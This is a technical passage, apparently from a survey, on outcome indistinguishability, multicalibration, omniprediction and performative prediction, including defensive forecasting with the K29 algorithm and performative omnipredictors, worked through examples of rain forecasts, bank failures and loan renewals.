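Pr[A = 1 on real data] − Pr[A = 1 on simulated data] = E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))].

A predictor passes the test if this expectation is within ε of zero. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, define OI directly in this form. Different choices of c give the conditions above:

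- If c is 1 for cases in a group and 0 elsewhere, the expectation is the group's share of the population times the difference between its event rate and its average forecast. Keeping it small for every group gives multiaccuracy.
- If c is 1 when the forecast equals v and 0 otherwise, keeping it small for every v gives calibration.
- If c is 1 when the case is in the group and the forecast equals v, keeping it small for every group and every v gives multicalibration.

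Tests can also be translated into groups. For any test that returns 0 or 1, c can only be −1, 0 or 1. For each forecast value v, the cases where c is 1 form one group and those where it is −1 form another. If the predictor is calibrated within all such groups, each contributes little to the expectation, so the predictor passes the test. Dwork and colleagues prove that OI with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration in this sense, and that OI with no access is equivalent to multiaccuracy. Deciding whether a case belongs to one of the groups takes about as much computation as running the corresponding test.

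The equivalence between OI and calibration within groups does not preserve tolerances. On east-wind days with a forecast of 0.3, the forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but those days are a tenth of the total, so the gap is 0.02. Suppose a developer rounds forecasts to m values and wants calibration to within α in every group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. The theorem requires OI with tolerance α²γ/m. For α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and m = 20, that is 0.000025. The equivalence is therefore much looser for small groups, where a given OI tolerance guarantees weaker calibration.

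### One predictor for many losses

Passing tests would be of little use if the resulting predictions led to bad decisions. Suppose a market trader must decide each morning whether to put up a cover. The cover costs 0.4 whether or not it rains, and rain on an uncovered stall costs 1. If p is the true probability of rain, the trader should put up the cover when p is at least 0.4. If the cover costs 0.6 instead, the threshold rises to 0.6.

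In this example, anyone who knows the true probabilities can switch from one loss to another without new data. A model trained directly to minimize one loss usually doesn't allow this. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has an infectious disease. A false negative does much more harm if the person works in a nursing home than if they only want to go for a walk. Doctors may also develop new treatments whose risks could not have been included in the original loss.

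To make this precise, let ℓ(y, t) be the loss of action t when the outcome is y, and let k(p) be the action with the lowest expected loss if p is the true probability. A benchmark rule c chooses an action c(x) for each case. A predictor f is an omnipredictor, for a class of losses and a class of benchmark rules, if for every loss in the class

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every benchmark rule c.

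The function k depends on the loss but not on the data, so the decision-maker can compute it without retraining. The true probabilities are an omnipredictor for every loss, since they lead to the best action in every case. The hard part is finding a learnable predictor with the same property for a useful class.

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proved that multicalibration is enough for convex losses that do not change too sharply with the action. Here the benchmark rules take the place of the groups, and multicalibration means that among cases with the same forecast, a rule's action is almost uncorrelated with the outcome. Because the loss is convex, using the rule's average action for all those cases would do about as well as varying it. The best constant action for cases with forecast v is k(v), the action chosen from the omnipredictor's forecast. They also show that multicalibration for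 the same class may not be enough when the loss is not convex.

### Good decisions in three steps

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct argument that does not need convexity. It works by going through the simulated outcomes:

1. In the simulation, the forecasts are the true probabilities by construction. The decisions k(f(x)) therefore have the lowest expected loss of any rule, including every benchmark rule.
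2. The decisions k(f(x)) have about the same expected loss on real outcomes as on simulated ones. The authors call this decision OI.
3. Each benchmark rule also has about the same expected loss on real outcomes as on simulated ones. This is hypothesis OI.

If the two approximations are each within ε, the real loss of the predictor's decisions exceeds the real loss of any benchmark rule by at most 2ε. The combined condition, called Loss OI, requires the difference in loss between a benchmark rule and the predictor's decisions to be about the same on real and simulated outcomes.

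The earlier algebra also shows which tests are needed. For any rule that takes action t(x), the loss on real outcomes minus the loss on simulated outcomes is

E[(ℓ(1, t(x)) − ℓ(0, t(x)))(y − f(x))].

For decision OI, the action depends only on the forecast, so calibration makes this difference small. For hypothesis OI, the action is c(x), and making the difference small requires multiaccuracy with the functions ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)) in place of groups. The combination of calibration and multiaccuracy is called "calibrated multiaccuracy". *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) splits the proof into two lemmas, one for the decisions and one for the benchmark rules.

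The weather service's forecasts meet both conditions exactly if the benchmark rules may use only the wind direction. With a cover that costs 0.4, a trader who follows the forecasts pays for covers on 500 days and suffers rain on 150 others, an average cost of 0.35 per day. The simulation also gives 0.35. The benchmark rules all cost more, with averages of 0.40 for covering every day, 0.42 for covering only in other winds, 0.48 for covering only in an east wind, and 0.50 for never covering. If the price of a cover rises to 0.6, the trader covers on the same days at an average cost of 0.45, while the best benchmark rule, never covering, costs 0.50.

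More demanding classes of losses and rules require more tests. If each benchmark rule chooses between two actions, as here, calibration plus multiaccuracy for the rules themselves is enough for every bounded loss. These conditions are also enough for the losses used in linear and logistic regression, even when the rules return numbers. For arbitrary losses and numerical rules, the predictor must be multiaccurate for every function of each rule's output, and there can be many more of these functions than rules.

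### Which tests are necessary

These results show that passing certain tests is sufficient for omniprediction, but they leave open whether it is necessary. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, October 2026) shows that plain omniprediction does not require calibration, multiaccuracy or multicalibration, or even that the average forecast match the overall frequency of the event. Loss OI, however, does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

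For omniprediction, the proof relies on the fact that moving each of an omnipredictor's forecasts part or all of the way towards the true probability cannot raise the expected loss of the resulting decisions. The new predictor is therefore still an omnipredictor, even if some forecasts move further than others.

In a small version of an example from Casacuberta and colleagues, each case has two independent yes-or-no features, and the event happens exactly when the features differ. Each benchmark rule can use only one feature, which by itself doesn't help predict the event. A constant forecast of 0.5 is multicalibrated for these rules, so it is an omnipredictor for the convex losses covered by the 2021 theorem. Raising the forecast to 1 when the features differ, and leaving it at 0.5 otherwise, gives another omnipredictor, but its average forecast is 0.75 and the event happens only half the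 time. They show that such predictors exist whenever some yes-or-no function is hard enough for the benchmark class to predict.

Such a predictor leads to good decisions but may give a poor estimate of what they will cost. Suppose the event is rain and the cover costs 0.6. The trader puts up the cover when the forecast is 1 and leaves it off when the forecast is 0.5. It never rains on the uncovered days, so the actual cost is 0.30 per day, but a trader who trusts the forecasts would expect to pay 0.55. This error doesn't affect the decision about the cover, but someone deciding whether to open a stall at all needs the right figure.

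Loss OI rules out such errors under mild conditions. Suppose that some action has the same loss whatever the outcome, as a forecast of 0.5 does under squared loss, and that always taking this action is one of the benchmark rules. That rule's loss is then identical on real and simulated outcomes. Under loss OI, the difference between its loss and the loss of the predictor's decisions is nearly the same on both, so the loss of the predictor's decisions must be nearly the same too, which is decision OI. Comparing the predictor's decisions with any other benchmark rule then gives hypothesis OI. The predictor needs to be calibrated only as far as the losses in the class require.

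A stronger guarantee, swap omniprediction, requires multicalibration. It lets the rival use a different benchmark rule for each forecast value. If cover costs 0.4, a rival to the weather service could cover only in an east wind when the forecast is 0.3 and always cover when it is 0.7. This costs 0.34 per day, less than the 0.35 the trader pays by following the forecasts.

Many current omniprediction algorithms are designed to produce predictors that satisfy Loss OI. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may be less efficient than they could be, since omnipredictors are more plentiful than predictors that satisfy Loss OI. But someone who also wants to know what loss to expect from each decision rule has a reason to want Loss OI, the stronger condition.

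### An alternative that contains loss minimization

OI is an alternative to loss minimization in that it sets a different condition for success. The two can rank predictors differently. Here are three predictors for the same 1,000 days, with the wind directions as groups:

| Forecasts | Multicalibrated | Squared loss | Trader's cost, cover at 0.4 | Trader's cost, cover at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
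| The original 0.3 and 0.7 | No | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Always 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 in an east wind, otherwise 0.25 or 0.75 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The constant forecast passes every test based on wind direction, because it rains on half the days with each wind direction. Yet it has a higher squared loss than the original forecasts, which fail. It also satisfies the definition of an omnipredictor, because its loss is no higher than that of the best rule based on wind direction alone. Passing undemanding tests gives only a weak guarantee.

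Adding tests fixes this. If the collection includes the group of days on which the original service forecast 0.7, the constant forecast fails, because it rains on 70% of those days. A developer who wants to do nearly as well as a certain rule can add that rule to the benchmark class and require Loss OI. OI contains loss minimization in the sense that, for any loss and any benchmark class, one can write tests that guarantee a loss close to the lowest in the class. One predictor can serve many losses at once if the tests cover all of them.

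Squared loss also reappears in the method for finding a predictor that passes. Dwork and colleagues start with any predictor, search the collection for a test that it fails, correct the forecasts and repeat. The search is called auditing. Suppose a test finds E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))] > ε, where c lies between −1 and 1. Replace f by f + εc, and move any forecast that falls outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. The change in expected squared loss is at most

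−2εE[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))] + ε²E[c(x, f(x))²],

which is less than −2ε² + ε² = −ε². If the gap has the opposite sign, subtracting εc has the same effect. A constant forecast of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so there are at most 0.25/ε² corrections. With ε = 0.05, that is 100. The falling loss shows that the procedure must end, but the developer stops when no test in the collection fails, not when the loss reaches its minimum. If someone later adds new features or new tests, the developer can resume from the current predictor.

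Ordinary loss minimization also produces predictors that pass some tests it doesn't explicitly enforce. Logistic regression combines features c(x) with adjustable weights, and the slope of its loss with respect to every weight is zero at the minimum. This means that E[c(x)(y − f(x))] = 0 for every feature, a condition called multiaccuracy. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues use this to build calibrated multiaccurate predictors by alternating between regression and recalibration. In preliminary experiments on several common losses, the resulting predictor was always competitive with the best linear predictor trained for each loss, and sometimes beat it.

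All of this assumes that the trader's cover does not affect the weather. A record of past days is then enough to calculate the loss that any benchmark rule would have incurred, including rules that nobody used. If covers affected the rain, a rule's loss would depend on the rain that the rule caused, and hypothesis OI would require a model of how the weather responds to covers.

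## The case for forecasts that stay calibrated while shaping outcomes

The tests of the weather service compared its forecasts with the rain that followed. We can test a forecaster who influences events in the same way, by comparing each published forecast with the outcome that follows it. This requires no model of how people respond, because the comparison doesn't depend on what would have happened after a different forecast. On this basis, Perdomo argues that a forecaster can change events and still give an honest signal of what will happen, and that a learning algorithm can always find such forecasts about as efficiently as when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

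The bank with two accurate forecasts shows the appeal of requiring forecasts to stay calibrated. Under squared loss, a forecast of 0.60 scored better than the accurate forecast of 0.30, although the bank then failed with probability 0.98. A depositor who reads "60%" would underestimate the risk of failure. The forecast of 0.60 does not meet Perdomo's standard, but 0.30 and 0.98 both do.

*Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2006) distinguishes statements, which can be tested and rejected as false, from decisions, which are judged by a loss function. The standard treats a forecast as a statement. Learning algorithms are usually judged by comparing their total loss with that of rival rules on the same outcomes. Vovk points out that this comparison suits a "small" decision maker, whose decisions do not affect what happens later. The forecaster who can start a bank run is not small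 in this sense, but the forecast can still be tested as a statement, because the test uses only the outcomes that actually occurred.

### Testing against outcomes that follow publication

Perdomo allows predictors to be random. As before, the outcome y may depend on both the features x and the published forecast p. For a collection C of tests, a predictor is ε-performatively multicalibrated if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C.

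The formula is the one from outcome indistinguishability. All that has changed is that y now occurs after people have seen p.

The strictness of the condition depends on C. If the only test is the constant c = 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is what Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani wanted in 1954. If C contains every bounded function of x and p, the forecast must be self-fulfilling in practically every case. For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition again means that no test in a corresponding collection can distinguish real outcomes from those simulated with probability p. Perdomo remarks that someone who looked only at such data might conclude that the forecaster was very good at forecasting and had no influence on the outcomes.

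For the bank, constant forecasts of 0.30 and 0.98 both pass every possible test, because the probability of failure under each forecast equals the forecast itself. A forecast of 0.60 fails the constant test by 0.38.

### Forecasting as a defence

A forecaster who doesn't know how the public will respond can't use the 1954 theorem to work out which forecast to publish. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), avoid this problem by analyzing the tester instead of the public.

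They describe testing as gambling. A forecast p is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A player called Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and may buy or sell any number of tickets at that price, but may never risk bankruptcy. Buying S tickets gains S(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a negative S means selling. If banks given a 0.30 chance of failing fail half the time, each ticket bought on them earns 0.20 on average. Skeptic discredits the forecasts by multiplying the initial capital many times over.

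Gambling is a very general form of testing. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that for any event with a probability below ε according to the forecaster, Skeptic has a betting strategy that multiplies Skeptic's starting money by more than 1/ε if the event happens. An ordinary statistical test rejects a theory when something happens that is very unlikely under the theory, so Skeptic can imitate any such test.

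Now suppose that before each forecast Skeptic must announce how many tickets S(p) to buy at every possible price p, and that S is continuous. The forecaster can then always prevent Skeptic from gaining:

- If S(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster publishes that price and Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S is positive at every price, the forecaster publishes 1. Skeptic pays 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
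- If S is negative at every price, the forecaster publishes 0. Skeptic gives away tickets that may pay 1.

A continuous function that is never zero has the same sign everywhere, so these cases cover every possibility. The argument assumes nothing about where outcomes come from, so Skeptic cannot get richer even if an opponent sees p and then picks y to make the forecast look bad, or if depositors react to p.

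The 1954 theorem applied the same fact to the public's response, so it needed that response to be continuous. Defensive forecasting applies it to the test, which the forecaster knows and can choose to be continuous. The method therefore works even if the forecaster doesn't know how people will respond and their response can change abruptly.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe defensive forecasting as keeping track of past mistakes and correcting for them. The forecaster has no theory of the world and does not try to foresee anything.

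### The K29 algorithm

A forecaster usually has to satisfy many tests at once. The K29 algorithm does this by combining the tests into a single betting function. It is named after a law of large numbers that Kolmogorov proved in 1929, as Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues explain in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*.

Take m tests c₁, …, cₘ with values between −1 and 1, each continuous in the forecast. Define

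k((x, p), (x′, p′)) = c₁(x, p)c₁(x′, p′) + … + cₘ(x, p)cₘ(x′, p′).

This function, called a kernel, measures how similarly the tests treat two pairs of case and forecast. In round t, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Observe the features xₜ. For any candidate forecast p, let Sₜ(p) be the sum of k((xₜ, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ))(yᵢ − pᵢ) over all earlier rounds i.
2. If Sₜ(1) ≥ 0, publish 1.
3. Otherwise, if Sₜ(0) ≤ 0, publish 0.
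4. Otherwise, Sₜ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a point between them where Sₜ is zero, by repeatedly halving the interval, and publish it.
5. Record the outcome yₜ.

Sₜ(p) is a sum of past errors that gives more weight to rounds similar to the present one under the tests. If the sum is positive, events in those rounds happened more often than predicted, so the algorithm moves to a higher forecast.

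The proof that this works follows the total error on each test,

Eⱼ(t) = the sum of cⱼ(xᵢ, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over rounds 1 to t.

Let Q(t) be the sum of the squares of these m totals. Round t adds cⱼ(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ) to the j-th total, and expanding the squares gives

Q(t) = Q(t − 1) + 2(yₜ − pₜ)Sₜ(pₜ) + k((xₜ, pₜ), (xₜ, pₜ))(yₜ − pₜ)².

The middle term is never positive. If the algorithm published 1, then yₜ − 1 is at most zero and Sₜ(1) is at least zero. If it published 0, then yₜ is at least zero and Sₜ(0) is at most zero. In the remaining case, Sₜ(pₜ) is zero. The last term is at most m, because it is a squared error times a sum of m squares, and none of these squares exceeds 1. So Q grows by at most m per round, and Q(T) ≤ mT. No single total can then exceed √(mT), so the average error on every test is at most √(m/T). With 100 tests and a million rounds, this bound is 0.01.

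The kernel can also represent an infinite collection of functions. Perdomo shows that a simple choice of k covers all linear functions of the features with coefficients of limited size, and that the total error on each function is then at most √(2T), however many features there are.

Vovk and colleagues tried K29 on a sequence of 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. Each of their tests focused on forecasts near one value. On the random bits, K29's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the fraction of ones so far. When the zeros began, K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly. When the ones began, they rose but lingered around 0.5, presumably because the earlier forecasts near 0.5 had been right, so there was little error to correct.

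### K29 and the bank

The following arithmetic applies K29's rule to the simplified bank, which none of these papers does. The bank fails with probability 0.30 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.98 otherwise. The forecaster faces a long series of identical banks, and the only test is the constant c = 1.

With this test the kernel always equals 1, so Sₜ is the total error so far. It starts at zero, and K29 publishes 1. If the bank fails, the total stays at zero and the next forecast is 1 again. If the bank survives, the total falls to −1 and the next forecast is 0. The forecast then stays at 0 until a bank fails and brings the total back to zero, so after the first forecast K29 always repeats the last outcome.

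Perdomo and Recht derive the same rule for an arbitrary sequence of yes-or-no events, and show that the average forecast is within 1/T of the average outcome after T rounds. Vovk and colleagues comment that when a forecaster has to pass only this test, the sum of the forecasts matches the sum of the outcomes almost perfectly, but every forecast is 0 or 1.

Let a be the long-run share of rounds with a forecast of 1. Such a forecast follows a failure, so a must equal the overall failure rate:

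a = 0.98a + 0.30(1 − a), which gives a = 0.30/0.32 = 0.9375.

| Forecast | Share of rounds | Failure rate | Contribution to the test c = 1 | Contribution to the test c = p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9375 | 0.98 | −0.01875 | −0.01875 |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.30 | +0.01875 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 0.9375 | 0 | −0.01875 |

The average forecast is 93.75%, and 93.75% of the banks fail, so the forecaster is honest by the 1954 standard. But neither forecast is accurate. A constant forecast of 30% would also have met that standard, and fewer than a third as many banks would have failed.

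The test c = p gives no weight to rounds with a forecast of 0, so their errors no longer cancel the errors in the other rounds. This leaves a gap of about 0.019, and the test rejects this run at any tolerance below that. If the developer adds c = p to the collection, K29's bound forces the average error on both tests towards zero. The bound doesn't determine whether the forecasts end up near 0.30 or near 0.98, because both values pass every test.

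### How sharp the tests can be

K29 requires tests that are continuous in the forecast. The usual form of multicalibration is stricter because it tests the cases whose forecast is exactly some value v. Dawid constructed a sequence on which every deterministic forecaster fails such exact tests. The event happens if the forecast is below 0.5 and does not happen otherwise, so each forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 in a predictable direction. Vovk and colleagues show that defensive forecasts on this sequence approach 0.5. Neither a continuous test nor an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision can then detect a fault.

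The bank that the government rescues is a milder version. Suppose the forecaster imitates the result of retraining on all past data by publishing just below 0.5 for a random 29% or so of such banks and 0.5 for the rest. Half of the banks then fail. The forecasts just below 0.5 are too low by about 0.48, because 98% of those banks fail, and the others are too high by 0.20, because only 30% do. Both errors come to about 0.14 when weighted by how often they occur, and they cancel because a continuous test treats the two forecasts almost identically. An accurate forecaster has to vary the forecast for such a bank, so randomization can be necessary when the response jumps.

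A sharp test that counts only forecasts below 0.5 still finds the error of 0.14. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.48, and every forecast of 0.5 or more is too high by at least 0.20, so any mixture fails either this test or the matching test for forecasts of 0.5 or more by at least 0.14. Perdomo's claim that calibrated forecasts are always achievable therefore holds for tests that are continuous in the forecast, but not for every test.

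Forecasters can pass even discontinuous tests if people react before the final random draw. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) proves this by smoothing a discontinuous test into a continuous one. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster needs to choose at random between at most two forecasts, which can be arbitrarily close together. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea in an algorithm for professional networks, where a platform predicts whether two members will connect. The outcome may depend on the two candidate forecasts and the probability of drawing each, but not on which one the platform draws.

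They regard this restriction as relatively minor because the two forecasts are almost equal, and a difference that small usually doesn't matter. But it can matter in one of their own examples, a platform that recommends a contact when the forecast exceeds some threshold. If the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold, whether the member sees the recommendation depends on the draw, and the guarantee for sharp tests no longer applies.

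### Outcomes with more than two values

For a yes-or-no event, repeatedly halving an interval finds a suitable forecast. When the outcome has many possible values, Sₜ becomes a vector and the search is harder. Vovk and colleagues proved that a suitable forecast still exists, using a fixed-point theorem that holds in infinitely many dimensions. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for outcomes that are categories, numbers or vectors. Its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

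One example is daily rainfall in all 50 American states. The algorithm outputs a joint distribution for the 50 amounts, and the tests check both the average for each state and how rainfall in each pair of states varies together. If storms that hit Massachusetts usually hit Rhode Island too, the forecasts have to reflect that.

### From a record of forecasts to a predictor

K29's bound applies to a sequence of forecasts the algorithm has already made. Perdomo and Recht stress that this is bookkeeping. The bound holds even if the past contains no information about the future, so by itself it is no reason to trust the next forecast.

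Perdomo obtains a guarantee for new cases by adding the assumption of outcome performativity, with a response that stays the same after training. A developer can then convert any online algorithm with a bound like K29's into a predictor:

1. Run the algorithm for n rounds on real cases, publishing every forecast. Before each round t, the record so far determines a function fₜ that gives the algorithm's forecast for any features x.
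2. Keep all the functions f₁, …, fₙ.
3. For each new case, choose one of these functions at random and publish its forecast.

Let B(n) be the online algorithm's bound on the total error of any test, which is √(mn) for K29 with m tests. Perdomo proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting predictor satisfies

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ B(n)/n + 4√((log m + log(1/δ))/n)

for all m tests at once.

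The proof compares the error the developer saw in each round with the error the same function would have if it were used again. The final predictor uses each fₜ equally often, so its error on a test is the average of the errors of f₁, …, fₙ. Given everything before round t, the expected error in that round is the error fₜ would have on a new case, and the observed error differs from it only by chance. These differences are bounded and have mean zero, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality the sum of n of them rarely exceeds a multiple of √n. The log m term appears because the bound must hold for every test at once.

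The proof places no conditions on how people's responses vary with the forecast, so they may change abruptly at any point. The predictor only reuses functions whose forecasts people in the training rounds have already reacted to, so it never has to guess how people would react to a new one.

For the same reason, the developer must draw one of the functions at random rather than average their forecasts. Suppose K29, again with only the constant test, forecasts bank failures in the rescue example. It repeats the last outcome, so by the same calculation as before, it publishes 1 in about 58% of rounds and 0 in the rest, and about 58% of banks fail. Its average forecast therefore matches the failure rate, and the random predictor preserves this match. If the developer instead published the average, 0.58, for every bank, the government would rescue them all and only 30% would fail.

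The randomness is a drawback for people who read the forecasts. Two banks with identical books may get forecasts of 1 and 0 because of a random draw, and neither number describes its bank well. Adding tests reduces this problem, but the randomness may be unavoidable where the response jumps.

### Stable under squared loss

Forecasts that pass the right tests are also performatively stable, meaning that no rival in the benchmark class has a lower loss on the data the forecasts bring about. Each rival is a rule h that assigns a forecast h(x) to every case x. Perdomo requires the predictor to pass the test c = p − ½ and, for each rival, the test c = h(x) − ½, all with tolerance ε.

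For squared loss, a short calculation gives the result. For any p, y and h = h(x),

(h − y)² = (p − y)² + (h − p)² − 2(h − p)(y − p).

We take expectations over the data that the predictor brings about. The term (h − p)² cannot be negative. In the last term, h − p equals (h − ½) − (p − ½), so the expectation of (h − p)(y − p) is the difference between two quantities that the tests keep within ε of zero. This difference is at most 2ε, which makes the whole last term at most 4ε. The rival's expected loss is therefore at most 4ε below the predictor's. Perdomo defines the loss with a factor of one half, so his bound is 2ε.

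Perdomo's own proof uses simulated outcomes, as the three-step argument for omniprediction does. It works for any proper loss, as long as the tests are matched to that loss.

Unlike the older results on retraining, the theorem allows people's response to change abruptly as the forecast changes. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can change what happens to the pupil. K29 followed by the conversion still yields a stable predictor. Farina and Perdomo's later result for no-regret algorithms extends stability to feedback that changes people's features, but it does not by itself make the forecasts calibrated.

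The argument does not prove that p is optimal, because it scores both p and the rival forecast against y, the outcome that followed when people saw p. If the rival forecast had been published instead, y might have been different. This is why a forecast of 0.30 for the bank is stable, even though publishing 0.98 would give a lower squared loss.

Dwork, Hays and colleagues make the same point about their online algorithm, and call optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement". Perdomo calls stability the natural limit of online calibration under feedback. Perdomo also constructs a case in which a predictor passes every continuous test to within any desired tolerance, yet has almost the highest possible performative risk.

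In the bank example, the forecast that minimizes squared loss is the one that ruins the bank, which is a reason to consider a method that doesn't try to minimize loss. But the tests accept a forecast of 0.98 as readily as one of 0.30. A developer who wants fewer banks to fail has to know what each forecast would cause, including forecasts that nobody has published.

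## The case for modelling the response and choosing the objective afterwards

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, propose learning a predictor that takes a case and a decision and estimates the probability that the event would occur if someone made that decision. The decision may be a forecast. Whoever is responsible for it then chooses a loss, which may count forecasting errors, bad outcomes or both, and uses the estimated probabilities to find the decision with the lowest expected loss.

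One of their examples is again the school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate. Suppose a pupil has a 60% chance of graduating without help and an 85% chance with a tutor. A single prediction can't match both probabilities, but a predictor that gives one number for each situation can, and it also shows the district how much a tutor would help.

In the 2023 thesis, Perdomo also argued that choosing the right loss can be harder than minimizing it. Developers usually choose a loss that rewards accuracy when forecasts can't affect outcomes, but when they can, two losses may express opposite aims. For example, the loss 1 − y is lowest when the event happens and the loss y is lowest when it doesn't, whatever the forecast. A developer who minimizes performative risk has to choose between them before training. Perdomo proposed instead to "learn once, and choose the right objective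 later".

### A probability for every decision

Kim and Perdomo assume outcome performativity, meaning that a decision can change a person's outcome but not the population or its features. The decision d comes from a finite list, such as whether to provide a tutor or which forecast to publish. The true probability that the event happens to a case with features x after decision d is p*(x, d). If the decisions are forecasts, p* is the response curve r from the bank example. p* may depend on x and d in any way, including with jumps.

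A loss ℓ(x, d, y) scores decision d for case x when the outcome is y. The expected loss of d is

(1 − p*(x, d))·ℓ(x, d, 0) + p*(x, d)·ℓ(x, d, 1).

Someone who knew p* could calculate the expected loss of every decision on the list and choose the decision with the lowest. Doing so for each case gives the best possible rule, whatever the loss and however common each kind of case is. One pass through the list is enough, even though the decision changes the outcome, because p*(x, d) already includes the effect of d.

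The true response may be too complicated to learn, or even to write down. Kim and Perdomo therefore look for a simpler model p(x, d) that still leads to good decisions. They define two things:

- The **derived rule** f for a loss ℓ is the rule that would be best if the model were true. For each case x, it chooses the decision d with the lowest value of (1 − p(x, d))·ℓ(x, d, 0) + p(x, d)·ℓ(x, d, 1).
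- A model is a **performative omnipredictor**, for a class of losses and a class of benchmark rules, if for every loss in the class its derived rule satisfies R(f) ≤ R(h) + ε for every benchmark rule h. Here R(h) is the expected loss when h makes the decisions and the outcomes follow p*.

R(h) is computed on the outcomes that h itself causes, so it is the performative risk of h. The derived rules are therefore performatively optimal up to ε.

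Miller and colleagues had also aimed for optimal models. Their method lets people's features change, but it assumes a simple form of response and minimizes a single loss. Kim and Perdomo require a fixed population but allow any response and any collection of bounded losses.

One could also describe the problem as a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a case, takes an action and receives a reward. Kim and Perdomo agree but point out that a single reward hides the variety of losses that one might apply to the same outcome. A company that records what each customer did can later work out which decisions would have served another goal, but it can't do this if it records only its profit from each customer.

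### Opposite goals and a regression that learns nothing

Kim and Perdomo illustrate the problem with a case in which x and d are each either +1 or −1, both values of x are equally common, and

p*(x, d) = 1/2 + βxd.

Suppose a lender contacts customers about renewing their loans. Let x be +1 for customers who prefer phone calls and −1 for those who prefer letters, and let d be +1 if the lender phones and −1 if it writes. If β is 0.3, a customer renews with probability 0.8 when the lender uses the customer's preferred method and 0.2 otherwise.

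A sales manager who wants renewals has the loss 1 − y and should use each customer's preferred method. A manager who takes over later and wants to wind the loans down has the loss y and should do the opposite. Each manager's expected loss is 0.2 under their own best rule and 0.8 under the other's.

An obvious way to learn the response is to contact customers at random and fit a logistic regression to the results:

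p(x, d) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + bd + c))).

Half of the customers who get a phone call renew, as do half of those who get a letter and half of those with each preference. Neither x nor d is correlated with the outcome on its own, so the best values of a, b and c are all zero, and this regression predicts 0.5 for every customer and every method. More data would not help. Because the predictions are all the same, both methods look equally good under either loss. If the lender breaks ties by always phoning, half the customers renew, and each manager has an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 0.2.

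Adding the product xd to the regression, with a coefficient of about 1.39, fixes this example by reproducing the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. But the true response may be arbitrarily complicated, and Kim and Perdomo want a method that works even when the developer guesses the form of the response wrongly. They therefore require the model to pass tests instead of matching p*.

### Two conditions on the model

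For a given loss, let M(h) be the expected loss that the model predicts for a rule h. To estimate it, one draws a case x, lets h make the decision, and simulates the outcome with probability p(x, h(x)). Kim and Perdomo's conditions compare this prediction with the real loss:

- **Performative OI:** for every loss in the class and every benchmark rule h, M(h) is within ε of R(h).
- **Performative decision OI:** for every loss in the class, M(f) is within ε of R(f), where f is the model's own derived rule for that loss.

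Both are forms of outcome indistinguishability, with losses as the tests. Each test is given the case, the decision and a real or simulated outcome, but not the model's probabilities. This is the lowest of the four levels of access that a medical board might have.

A model that meets both conditions is a performative omnipredictor with error 2ε. The proof follows the three-step argument for ordinary omniprediction. For any loss in the class and any benchmark rule h,

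R(f) ≤ M(f) + ε ≤ M(h) + ε ≤ R(h) + 2ε.

The first inequality follows from performative decision OI. The second holds because f makes the best decision for every case if the model is true, so the model cannot predict a lower loss for any other rule. The third follows from performative OI. Kim and Perdomo observe that the proof uses only one direction of each condition. It only requires that the model doesn't underestimate the loss of its own rule, or overestimate the loss of a benchmark rule, by more than ε.

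Performative OI alone is not enough. Suppose the lender's benchmark rules are to phone everyone and to write to everyone, and a model has the customers' preferences backwards. It predicts that customers renew with probability 0.2 when the lender uses their preferred method and 0.8 when it doesn't. For each benchmark rule, the model correctly predicts that half of all customers will renew, so it satisfies performative OI with no error. But its derived rule for the sales manager is to phone the people who prefer letters and write to the people who prefer calls. The model predicts a loss of 0.2 for this rule. The real loss is 0.8, which is worse than the 0.5 of either benchmark rule.

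Performative decision OI rules this model out because the predicted and real losses of its derived rule differ by 0.6. In general, a derived rule chooses the decision with the lowest predicted loss, so it tends to choose decisions whose loss the model underestimates.

The failed regression shows that performative decision OI isn't enough either. If ties go to phoning, the regression correctly predicts a loss of 0.5 for its own rule under both objectives. But it also predicts 0.5 for the rule that uses each customer's preferred method, when the sales manager's actual loss under that rule would be only 0.2. If that rule is in the benchmark class, the regression fails performative OI, and its own rule does worse than the benchmark by 0.3.

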